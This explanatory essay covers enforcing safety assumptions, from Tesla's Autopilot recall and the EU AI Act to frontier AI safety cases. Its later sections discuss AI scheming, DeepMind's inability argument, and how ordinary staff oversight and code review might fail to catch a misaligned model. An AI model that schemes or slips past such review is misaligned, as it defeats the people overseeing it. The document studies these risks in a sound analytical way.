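A hospital that hires a second administrator to meet the developer's restriction still has to keep both trained and stop busy departments from cancelling the weekly maintenance hour. Most repairs leave conditions like these, and somebody has to make sure that people meet them. An assumption is *enforceable* by a party that relies on it if that party can observe whether the assumption holds and act when it doesn't.

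The same assumption can be enforceable by one party and not by another.

| Assumption | Who relies on it | Can they observe it? | Can they act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway has the latest update | The hospital | Yes, from the version number | Yes, by ordering the administrator to install it |
| The gateway has the latest update | The developer | Only if gateways report their version | Only if it has built in a way to install updates or close remote access |
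| Doctors don't lend their accounts | The hospital | Rarely | Yes, through discipline |
| Administrators have no malicious intent | The developer | No | No |

The action also has to come in time. If an annual audit reveals that a former nurse's account stayed open for eight months, the hospital can close the account, but it can't recover the records she copied.

Design, contracts, law and monitoring differ in which of the two abilities they provide.

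| Instrument | Who observes | Who acts | What stays unenforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The product's sensors and software, continuously | The product, often within seconds | Whatever no sensor can detect, such as understanding or intent |
| Contract | The employer or buyer, if it has logs or a right to inspect | The same party, usually after the harm | Undiscovered breaches, and the conduct of outsiders such as thieves |
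| Law | Public authorities, mainly through documents and incident reports | The authorities, through fines and orders | How well people perform a duty that they formally carry out |
| Monitoring | Whoever runs the checks, at intervals | Nobody, without authority from another source | Everything, if nobody acts on the results |

### Driver attention as a monitored condition

Many cars have Level 2 automation, which steers and keeps a distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises. It is safe only if the driver watches the road. A carmaker that only states this in the manual can't observe whether drivers comply or respond if they don't. A sensor in the steering wheel provides some evidence of whether the driver is paying attention, and a camera facing the driver provides more. If the car also responds to what the sensors detect, paying attention becomes a condition for using the function.

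UN Regulation 157, an international rule in force since January 2021, takes this approach for automated lane-keeping systems, a more advanced function that drives the car on motorways without supervision. The driver may look away but must be available to take over. The car must detect whether she is in her seat with her belt fastened. It must also treat her as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the car's controls.

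The table shows the slowest response that the rule allows, up to the demand to take over, when the driver falls asleep and gives no further signs.

| Seconds since the last signs | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 30 | Treats her as unavailable and warns her |
| 45 | Demands that she take over |
| 55 or later | Begins to bring itself to a stop |

At 130 km/h, the highest speed the amended regulation allows, the car travels about 2 km in 55 seconds. This delay is tolerable because the car is still driving itself. In a Level 2 car, nobody would be watching the road during those 2 km, so its monitor has to respond much faster.

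Common Criteria evaluators assume that an administrator is competent, whereas the regulation requires this car to treat its driver as unavailable until it has evidence that she is available. That evidence is indirect. A driver who blinks and turns her head while arguing with a passenger meets the criteria, but she may need more than ten seconds to understand the traffic around her. If she doesn't respond, the car stops automatically, and its safety then depends on whether the drivers behind notice.

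### The Autopilot recall of December 2023

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, investigated whether it kept drivers sufficiently engaged. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, covers 956 reported crashes. Investigators set aside 489 of them, for example because another vehicle was at fault or the data were insufficient. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

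- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off the automatic steering.

NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role. The agency attributed the pattern to a mismatch between Autopilot's weak checks on drivers' attention and the confidence drivers gained from a system that was easy to switch on and did much of the driving.

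The regulator was concerned with whether the car's controls suited the drivers it would actually have, and it concluded that the misuse was foreseeable. Constant attention was therefore an unrealistic assumption for that design. A defender of Tesla could argue that the drivers were at fault because a Level 2 system is meant for use under constant supervision, but that may settle only who was to blame for a particular crash.

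On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall for about two million cars, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, describes the five parts of the remedy.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't notice that the steering function has switched off | An optional setting under which an accidental override also switches off cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably |
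| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention requirements on the approach to traffic controls |
| Drivers stop attending as soon as they switch Autopilot on | Closer monitoring in the moments after activation |
| Drivers stop attending later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Drivers miss the alerts | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

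The suspension is the clearest case of enforcement because the car both detects inattention and withdraws the function. The optional setting is much weaker. It was off by default on cars already in use, and NHTSA's testers found that drivers could change it even while driving, so the people whose mistakes it was supposed to reveal could decline it. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, made the same complaint to Fortune (2024) and doubted that much analysis had gone into the changes.

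### Whether the remedy worked

On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes of cars that had the remedy, the results of preliminary tests, and the optional setting. It also mentions updates that Tesla had released outside the recall, although they appeared to address the same problems. One of these was meant to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning.

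NHTSA had counted 20 crashes of cars with the remedy. Nine were collisions with something in the car's path, six happened on slippery roads, and five followed an accidental override of the steering. The remedy therefore didn't eliminate any of these three kinds of crash. The count doesn't show whether crashes became rarer, because that also depends on how far the cars were driven, so NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy.

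The agency's test centre also compared cars before and after the remedy, obscuring the camera in cars that had one. It found no difference in when the sequence of warnings began. This is direct evidence against one possible benefit, earlier warnings, but only when the camera can't see the driver. The comparison didn't measure the effect of the suspensions, or of the warnings when the camera has a clear view.

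For each change it examined in detail, NHTSA asked Tesla how it had validated the design, including any trials with human participants, and whether it had predicted the percentage of crashes the change would prevent. These are the right questions for a remedy that works by changing people's behaviour, because new warning software, unlike a replacement for a cracked bolt, helps only if drivers respond to it.

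The official count of completed repairs doesn't reflect this difference. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) as remedied by January 2026, but a car can be counted even if its driver has never switched on the optional setting.

RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations* lists the inquiry into the remedy as still open almost two years after it began. The list must date from after 18 March 2026, because it shows as closed a preliminary investigation that the regulator closed that day. The available evidence suggests that parts of the remedy were weak, but doesn't establish how much the whole remedy reduced crashes.

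The preliminary investigation that closed in March concerned Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also needs supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the suspected problem as the system failing to detect when visibility was too poor for it to work properly and to warn the driver appropriately. Monitoring the driver closely is of limited use unless the car also monitors itself, because even an attentive driver may not realise that the cameras have stopped detecting obstacles.

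Regulators can also address what drivers expect before they get into the car. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that the department found in December 2025 that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" were misleading, and that Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing. electrive's *Autopilot debate* (2026) reports that Tesla also stopped including basic Autopilot as standard on new cars in North America from 23 January 2026. Neither change does much about the habits of people who already own the recalled cars.

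### What an employment contract adds

The hospital can write penalties for malicious behaviour into its gateway administrator's employment contract, though the gateway can't monitor her intentions the way a car monitors a driver's eyes. The Common Criteria mention such penalties as a measure that evaluators don't check.

A contract lets the hospital act on a breach but doesn't help it discover one. Suppose an administrator could sell patient records for €5,000 and would lose €60,000 in earnings if the hospital dismissed her. If she cared only about money, the threat of dismissal would deter her only if she thought the chance of discovery was greater than 1 in 12. Doubling the penalty would lower this threshold to 1 in 24. But if she can delete the gateway's log entries, she may think the chance is close to zero, and then no realistic penalty would deter her. The separate log server in the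 gateway's security target makes the contract credible because the gateway's administrators have no access to it.

Penalties work poorly against mistakes. An administrator who expects to lose a month's pay for enabling the wrong account has a reason to close it and tell nobody. The hospital then learns less about its errors than it would have without the penalty. An employer can avoid this by punishing deliberate abuse and concealment, and by promising not to punish people who promptly report honest mistakes.

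A contract binds only the people who sign it, so it does not constrain a thief who uses an administrator's account. The administrator also does not breach the contract if a caller deceives her while she is following procedure.

A contract between companies can also leave the developer with little financial reason to help the operator comply. Suppose the gateway's developer offers to pay for any break-in, provided that the hospital installs every update within a week. The hospital then has a reason to install updates promptly, but the developer has little financial reason to remind it, because a missed update releases the developer from having to pay. The clause settles which company bears the loss, but it does nothing for a patient whose records are on the internet. The developer could show that it cared about the updates themselves by having the gateway report its version and by phoning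 customers who fall behind.

If the administrator works for an outside contractor, the hospital needs powers that an employer would usually have. These include the right to inspect her laptop, to have her removed from the work, and to be told of any break-in at the contractor within a day. Without these powers, the hospital would depend on the contractor both to discover a breach and to respond to it.

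### How the EU AI Act divides human oversight

A law can impose duties on organisations that have no contract with each other. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does this for *high-risk* AI systems, which include software for selecting job applicants. It distinguishes the deployer from the *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. Suppose the hospital buys software that ranks applicants for nursing posts, and a recruiter reviews the ranking before anyone receives a rejection.

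Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures that are appropriate for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Three other articles support this division between provider and deployer.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | In the hospital's case |
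|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Assess the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reduce them, first of all through design | Consider recruiters who interview the top ten and never open the other applications |
| 13 | Provider | Supply clear instructions, including the oversight measures and the known circumstances that create risks | Explain that the ranking is unreliable for nurses who trained abroad |
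| 14 | Provider | Make effective oversight possible, through built-in measures, measures for the deployer, or both | Show the reasons for each rank, let the recruiter override it, and specify a check of low-ranked applicants |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions; assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system and keep its logs | Appoint a qualified recruiter, give her time for the check, and let her overrule the software |

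This resembles the Common Criteria's division between system objectives and environment objectives, but there are two differences. Article 26 binds the hospital by law, which a security target can't do. Article 9 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, whereas the tracing rules don't favor design. The provider of the ranking software therefore can't just assume that recruiters read every application.

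*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* means use outside the system's intended purpose that results from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A recruiter who uses the software to rank current employees for redundancy would be a clear example. It is less clear whether the term covers a recruiter who uses the software for its proper purpose but accepts every ranking without thinking. Article 14 addresses her more directly by requiring that the system enable overseers to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But she may be aware of the bias and still not resist it, and a warning on the screen might satisfy a literal reading of the requirement without changing what she does.

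These duties don't apply yet, so there is no evidence yet of how authorities enforce them. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

### Whether a duty to oversee makes oversight effective

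Critics of such laws object that a duty to oversee a system doesn't make the oversight effective. Someone can have the competence, training and authority to catch errors and still not catch them. Most of the voters in Ann Arbor and most of the testers in Anthropic's trial missed problems they could have caught. A hospital could likewise appoint a well-qualified recruiter, keep her training certificate on file and still send out every rejection the software proposed.

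Appointing the recruiter to check the ranking could make matters worse. The provider might use her check to justify a less accurate ranking, and the hospital might blame her when the check fails. If she has an hour to review 400 applications, she has nine seconds for each, so neither the provider nor the hospital is really relying on her judgement.

One reply is that the Act requires more than appointing an overseer. Article 26 also requires that the overseer have the "necessary support", and an authority could reasonably find that nine seconds per application isn't enough. It could show this from the logs and the recruiter's timetable, without proving what she was thinking. Article 14 also requires that people can *effectively* oversee the system. If nearly all trained recruiters miss the same obvious error on the same screen, the provider will struggle to argue that its design allows this.

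This reply works against an employer that gives the recruiter an impossible task, but less well against one that gives her plenty of time, which she spends on other things. Article 14 mostly covers what overseers are able to do. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the AI system but does not expressly require the deployer to measure how many errors the overseer catches. The hospital could measure this by planting strong fictitious applications with low ranks.

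The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by matching faces in a crowd with a database. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each overlooked 20% of false matches independently, both would overlook only 4%. But if the second person usually trusts the first, the rate could be close to 20%. A log of two people pressing a button at different times doesn't prove that both compared the faces.

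The objection therefore holds against a duty to appoint an overseer on its own. It is weaker against the provider's duties, because a company can redesign a screen more easily than a recruiter can stay alert all afternoon. Similarly, before the Autopilot recall, American law already made drivers responsible for their cars, but the regulator still had to act against the manufacturer to get better controls. The AI Act's impact will depend largely on whether authorities judge "effectively" by measured performance or by the presence of a button and a training certificate.

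### Leading indicators and assumption-based planning

Fines and recalls usually come after harm has occurred. A *leading indicator* is a sign, visible before an accident, that risk is increasing. Organisations often choose general measures, such as the number of overdue maintenance jobs. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, proposed a more specific method in *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (2015), in which engineers list the assumptions their safety analysis depends on and devise a check for each important one.

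Leveson considers several ways such assumptions can turn out to be false. The engineers may have been wrong from the start. People may build, operate or maintain the system differently than the engineers expected. Or an assumption may be true at first and become false as people find shortcuts or the surroundings change. Tests before the system goes into service can reveal the first kind of error, but only continued checking can reveal a gradual change.

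She adapts several ideas from *assumption-based planning*, which James Dewar and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, originally for the US Army. Their method starts with assumptions that are *load-bearing*, meaning that the plan would have to change if they failed, and *vulnerable*, meaning that plausible events could make them fail during the life of the plan. Planners then use three devices:

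- A *shaping action* helps to keep the assumption true.
- A *hedging action* prepares for the possibility that it fails.
- A *signpost* is an event or threshold that indicates that the assumption has become more vulnerable, so that planners should reconsider it.

Leveson prefers to ask whether an assumption is vulnerable instead of estimating the probability that it will fail, because people are bad at estimating the probability of rare events. For example, a hospital can see that its personnel department could forget some resignations without knowing whether it forgets 1% or 3% of them.

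The personnel department's reports are a good test of the method. The gateway's security target assumes that the department tells the administrator the same day somebody leaves. This assumption is load-bearing because the administrator and the gateway have no other source for this information. It is also vulnerable because the clerk who sends the reports has many other tasks on the last day of the month.

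| Device | For the personnel department's reports |
|---|---|
| Shaping action | The payroll software sends the report automatically when a clerk enters a leaving date |
| Hedging action | Every account closes after 30 days unless the owner's manager renews it |
| Leading indicator | Each Monday the security officer compares open accounts with the payroll and records how long each former employee's account has been open |
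| Signpost | The hospital begins to use staff who aren't on its payroll |

Suppose in the first quarter the officer finds two accounts that each stayed open three days too long, or six account-days in total. In April the hospital starts hiring nurses through an agency. These nurses aren't on the payroll, so the Monday comparison flags all of them, including those still working there. The officer soon learns to ignore agency names, and the indicator no longer works for the group most likely to leave without notice.

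The signpost is there to prevent this. When the hospital signs the agency contract, the officer should get the agency's weekly staff list and add it to his comparison. He might then find six accounts in the second quarter that stayed open for an average of two weeks, or 84 account-days. Late closures have tripled, but the total time in which someone could have misused an account is 14 times as long. If nobody stole a record in either quarter, a hospital that counted only incidents would have noticed no change.

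Leveson also wants engineers to record how and when somebody will check each assumption, and what will happen if it has failed. The planned response is easy to neglect. The officer can have the six accounts closed, but he has no authority over the personnel department or the agency. If he only sends them a complaint every quarter, the hospital observes the failure without correcting it. The hospital could agree in advance that the personnel director must propose a change to the board if there are more than 20 account-days in a quarter, and that the agency loses its access if it twice fails to supply its list.

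An indicator can also change for reasons unrelated to the assumption. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly counts of hands-on-wheel warnings, which could serve as a leading indicator of driver inattention. But Tesla had changed the sensitivity of part of its monitoring after the recall, so a rise in warnings could result from less attentive drivers or from stricter software. To tell which, an analyst would have to compare periods with the same settings.

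The people being monitored may also influence the figures. If the personnel director's bonus depends on the number of account-days, a clerk who reports a resignation a week late has a reason to enter a later leaving date. The officer can guard against this by comparing a few leaving dates with the ward rotas, which the clerk doesn't control.

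## Assumptions about staff and customers in frontier AI safety cases

Outsiders who read a safety case for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models, seldom have a second source like the hospital security officer's ward rotas. The company that writes the case also builds the model and employs the people who oversee it, so readers mostly have to rely on its account of how those people work. Customers have a further problem, because they get the model without the staff who oversee it at the company.

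### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case about *scheming* by the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model schemes if it covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. DeepMind didn't try to show that the model's goals were good. It offered an *inability* argument, that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if its goals were bad:

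1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled people and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. It therefore can't cause severe harm by scheming.

DeepMind supported the second premise with tests of the model. The first premise rests partly on a claim about employees: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." If managers and colleagues catch all but the most skilled saboteurs, the argument goes, they would also catch a model less skilled than the saboteurs they miss.

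*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in all. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise relied on published documents. They didn't see any fuller risk analysis or description of oversight that DeepMind may have had.

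The review can therefore show that the published argument doesn't establish its conclusion, but not that DeepMind oversees its models badly. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a deployment or meant it as exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is a hard test for a research paper. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

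DeepMind wrote its safety case for "internal deployment" without specifying which teams would use the model, for what tasks or under what supervision. The term could mean DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android, Chrome and Gmail. If it means DeepMind alone, the people watching the model are colleagues of those who built it, but if it means all of Google, they include engineers on a mapping product who may never have heard of scheming. Even specifying DeepMind alone might not resolve the ambiguity, since the barriers between DeepMind and the rest of Google may be weaker than those between Google and the internet.

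A Common Criteria evaluator would probably have sent back the assumption of "default oversight" as too vague, because nobody can check whether a real office meets it until someone specifies what it involves. Barrett and colleagues wanted to know who reviews the model's work, who may approve it, how quickly anyone can intervene, whom they alert and how they shut the model down.

### Whether ordinary oversight prevents severe harm

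DeepMind labelled its evidence for the premise about employees "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper. The closest they found was a short paragraph stating that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company.

The reviewers offered two main counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to a sensitive system made a change without needing any stealth, and the ordinary controls did not stop it.

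DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, which lost less than half of the $1 billion.

DeepMind could reply that both events were accidents, whereas its case is about sabotage. It could reword the premise to say that employees under default oversight can't cause severe harm *on purpose*. This would help less than it seems to, because a colleague who approves a change can't see the motive behind it. If she can miss a disastrous change made by accident, she could also miss one made deliberately. However, very few of the enormous number of changes companies make end in disaster, and a saboteur can't be sure which ones will slip through. The CrowdStrike failure disproves the word "cannot", but it can't be used to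 estimate how often sabotage would succeed.

The historical record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because few employees want to seriously harm their employer. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, 1 in 100,000 attempts serious sabotage in any year, and oversight stops only half of the attempts. The company would face an average of one attempt every ten years and one success every twenty. It would probably get through a decade without any successful sabotage, and its managers could easily conclude that their oversight worked, even though it fails half the time. DeepMind's case supposes that the model is misaligned, so a record that owes so much to employees' good intentions offers little reassurance about the model.

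The argument applies to AI only if two more assumptions hold. Staff must watch a model at least as closely as they watch each other, and models must resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind itself raised doubts about both. It noted that a model may act faster than people can respond, have more opportunities to do harm, or write code that its reviewers can't follow. It also noted that large volumes of AI-written code could weaken review, and that a company may have economic reasons to supervise its models less.

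Barrett and colleagues added that many copies of one model share the same weaknesses. If one engineer in a department of fifty misunderstands a safety rule, the others may notice, but fifty copies of a model may all misunderstand it in the same way. People also tend to check a system less as they come to trust it. And if AI helps to write the software that monitors AI, oversight partly depends on the AI being monitored.

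DeepMind described its own doubts as important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that it had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. For a research paper, listing the doubts may be enough, but a decision to deploy needs answers to them. (The reviewers also thought the tests gave only weak support to the second premise, as far as real deployments were concerned.)

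To fix this, they suggested limiting the claim to a particular environment with particular oversight, and treating the case as inapplicable wherever that oversight is missing. The claim would be much narrower, but somebody could check it.

Claims about oversight are also claims about the organisation that carries it out, but safety cases for frontier AI tend to neglect organisations. Feakins and colleagues criticise safety case writers for concentrating on the moment of deployment and saying little about the decisions before and after it. They single out one paper for implying that arguments from organisational culture matter only for systems with low capabilities, and suggest instead that a more capable and opaque system needs a safer organisation around it. Both positions are partly right. A developer's good habits cannot prove that a powerful model is harmless, but DeepMind's argument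 depends on those habits, so it needs evidence of them.

### A robot maker that tried to reuse the case

Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield both worked on the review and on the trial with a fictional robot company. The trial took four people twelve weeks and was published in August 2026. The company, "RobotCorp", makes robots that work beside people in car factories and laboratories, and its chief executive wants an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. DeepMind had published a safety case for that model, so the team first asked whether RobotCorp could build its own case on DeepMind's.

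Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind's argument didn't carry over to RobotCorp, mainly because it relied on oversight at Google. RobotCorp would be buying the model, but not Google's reviewers, monitoring and habits. In the notation K, S ⊢ R, the customer gets S and has to supply its own K. They concluded that DeepMind's inability argument was really a *control* argument, one that depends on safeguards around the model. A genuine inability argument would hold for any buyer, even one with no safeguards.

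The two companies also had different ideas of how much harm was too much. The table compares DeepMind's case with the draft the team eventually wrote.

| | DeepMind's case | RobotCorp's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | "Internal deployment", undefined | The team that develops the robots' software |
| Harm that the case rules out | Severe harm, undefined | A loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty |
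| Oversight | Whatever employees normally receive | A list of checks, including two reviewers for safety-relevant changes |
| Period | The near future | Three months |
| Decision that it supports | Unclear | Whether to pay for more safety work |

RobotCorp's financial limit is a hundredth of the one DeepMind's reviewers chose. A model could kill a factory worker and still meet DeepMind's claim as the reviewers understood it.

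The team first adopted DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on employees. They later withdrew it because it contained no measurable quantity, so no evidence could count against it, and replaced it with a claim that RobotCorp could test. RobotCorp's checks must catch at least a proportion E of the harmful changes that testers plant in the code, without raising so many false alarms that the developers can't work. The claim assumes that whoever writes these changes programs at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer.

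The team left E blank, but invented figures can illustrate how high it might need to be. The draft allows a 1 in 40,000 probability that scheming causes unacceptable harm within three months. Suppose the agent makes one attempt in that time, and harm follows only if both the code checks and the physical limits on the robot fail. If they fail independently, each can let through 1 attempt in 200, so E would be 99.5%. To be 95% confident of that figure, RobotCorp would have to plant about 600 harmful changes and catch every one. A second attempt by the agent would double the risk.

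Some of the checks are automatic, which leaves less for RobotCorp's reviewers to do. For the rest, the draft requires that the engineer who instructed the agent not review the result, and that reviewers first read a change without the agent's explanation of it. RobotCorp would then compare reviewers who had seen the explanation with reviewers who hadn't, and record whether either group caught fewer faults as the work went on. Any such decline may matter most, given how often people approve an agent's requests after a long session. The team had no real reviewers, so the draft still lacks all of this evidence.

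Several assumptions about staff survived the redesign:

- RobotCorp forbids its safety and cybersecurity teams to use the agent, so that the agent can't help to produce the evidence about itself. This is only a rule so far, and someone could break it without anyone noticing.
- Working with the agent for months may change how employees behave in ways that nobody can foresee. The team rated this doubt as serious and thought that no further evidence could remove it.
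- A separate safety case, which the team didn't write, is supposed to deal with malicious people.

Treating malicious people and scheming models as separate threats can leave out cases that involve both people and models. When the team compared its draft with British guidance on insider threats, it found that it hadn't considered an AI agent that influences employees or makes a malicious employee more capable. The draft classifies such cases by their dominant cause, but the team hadn't tried this rule on any of them.

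### The three-month claim and the smaller decision

RobotCorp's main claim is that the probability of unacceptable harm from three months' use of the agent is below 1 in 10,000. If the risk were that high every quarter, it would come to about 1 in 2,500 a year. The team gave no derivation for the figure, so it's a target the company has chosen, not yet a result.

The claim covers three months but applies to only one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions, so it doesn't assume that these will stay the same. If RobotCorp changes any of them, the agent can no longer add code to the product and can only make proposals until it passes the tests again. DeepMind's case had no comparable rule, although developers are always working on abilities that could invalidate the case. One is a model's understanding of its own situation, which usually makes it a more useful product.

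The robots, however, will be in factories for years, and the draft counts harm over their whole working lives. Suspending the agent in the third month does nothing about code it wrote in the first. The company relies on audits of released software, recalls and physical limits on the robots to address that code, so it also depends on customers responding to recalls.

The team couldn't make a convincing case for deployment, so it now asks the head of product development to decide only whether to pay for building the controls and collecting the evidence. A mistake at this stage costs money, and she can reverse it. This is sensible when most of the evidence doesn't exist yet, provided nobody later presents her approval as a finding that the agent is safe.

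A safety case also depends on the decision-maker understanding it. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of this understanding, such as predicting which claims would fail if the supplier updated the model, or finding an error that an expert had planted in the case. Nobody has taken these tests yet. In a large company, the chief executive might rely on the head of technology, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. The chief executive's signature is then evidence of understanding only if each of them had good reasons to trust the next.

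### Shipping models with conditions of use

After the trial, the team proposed that developers of frontier models provide explicit conditions of use, just as makers of safety components provide assumptions of use. Developers would also describe how the model can fail and specify which version of it their test results came from.

For a coding agent, one condition might be that two engineers who did not instruct the agent review every safety-relevant change, and that neither reviews more than twenty a day. A company with two programmers would see immediately that it couldn't comply, whereas RobotCorp spent weeks discovering a similar mismatch.

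Developers can object that they don't know what their customers will do. The same model may write robot software for one company and answer letters for another, and no list of conditions could cover every use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this objection. It notes that what a frontier system can do depends on its instructions, its tools and the systems around it, and that methods for anticipating misuse are immature. But it also reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so the difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain the shortage of lists.

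The reform can be useful without a complete list. Without imagining RobotCorp, DeepMind could have written down which kinds of oversight its own argument required. Customers could then have compared those with the oversight they had.

Developers could also shift blame through conditions of use. A developer might require "appropriate human oversight" and then treat every accident as a breach of that condition. The example about two engineers is harder to abuse because the developer has to state how much oversight is enough.

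### How other developers describe the people they rely on

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against model theft, excluded some insiders from the attackers it had to withstand. This exclusion resembles the assumption of a trusted administrator in the network device profile. It's more informative than "default oversight" because readers can see which attackers the claim leaves out. But an excluded insider could steal the model even if Anthropic met its standard. To judge how much that matters, a reader would need to know how many people the exclusion covers and what else limits them.

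OpenAI stated some of its assumptions in guidelines of 29 September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover one stage of training, reinforcement learning, but not deployment inside or outside the company. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

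Two of the guidelines involve people directly. Staff, helped by AI agents, review training data, and an urgent alert goes to a person on call. The review depends on the reviewers' attention, with the usual problems. For urgent alerts, OpenAI recommends that the system also pause the affected training run automatically, so that the run doesn't continue unattended if the person on call is slow to respond. The hospital's officer, by contrast, had to cancel a suspicious account before it opened. Neither the pause nor the person on call helps if the alert never goes off. OpenAI also recommends storing records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter, which serves the same purpose as the hospital's separate log server.

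OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) defines internal deployment as the stage at which the company's employees use models for practical work. This stage comes between research and external release, and a model has to pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI also says it monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. This account is clearer than anything the reviewers found in DeepMind's case, but it leaves open how many employees are involved and what counts as practical work, which could be anything from drafting emails to changing the monitoring software.

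Most companies' published policies are less specific about who is responsible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median score for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

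These scores measure what companies have written down, and practice may be better or worse. A firm with an excellent risk officer would score badly if its policy never mentioned that person. But outsiders have little else to go on if they want to know whether anybody could stop a release. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including a pause in development, and that it's unclear who makes the final decision. They also calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall isn't due to unsolved research problems.

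Some governments now attach legal consequences to these policies. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a safety policy that meets specified criteria, and signing is one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish such policies, which must also cover internal use, and a company that violates its own policy can be fined up to $1 million.

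Fines for broken promises can discourage companies from making precise ones. An investigator can check whether a company kept a promise to have two people review every high-risk use of a model, but a company can hardly break a promise that it "may consider" a second review. A legal duty for companies to follow their own policies therefore works well only alongside rules about what those policies must contain. The European code has such rules.

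### Judges and people who correct AI

Some proposals for making AI safe depend more directly on human judgement. In 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute sketched a safety case based on *debate*, in which AI systems argue against each other and human judges assess the arguments. They hope that people can recognise a flaw once an opponent points it out, even if they could not have found it themselves. If so, judges could supervise systems that know much more than they do.

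The judges don't have to be infallible for this to work, but their mistakes mustn't follow a pattern that a debater could learn to exploit. Suppose each judge decides wrongly in 20% of debates. If three judges err independently, their majority verdict is wrong in about 10% of debates. If all three share a misconception, they will be wrong together, and a debater who benefits from it has a reason to exploit it again. Adding judges therefore reduces only the independent errors. An experiment to support such a safety case would have to look for shared errors, because an average accuracy of 80% wouldn't reveal them.

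Koen Holtman, who works on the theory of AI agents, addressed another part of the problem in 2020 with a proof about an agent that accepts correction from people. Such proofs are valuable because oversight is pointless if the system resists it. But the proof covers only how the agent responds to a correction, so anyone relying on it must still assume that people will give good corrections. If an operator misreads a dial and gives the agent a worse goal, an agent that works exactly as the proof requires will adopt it.

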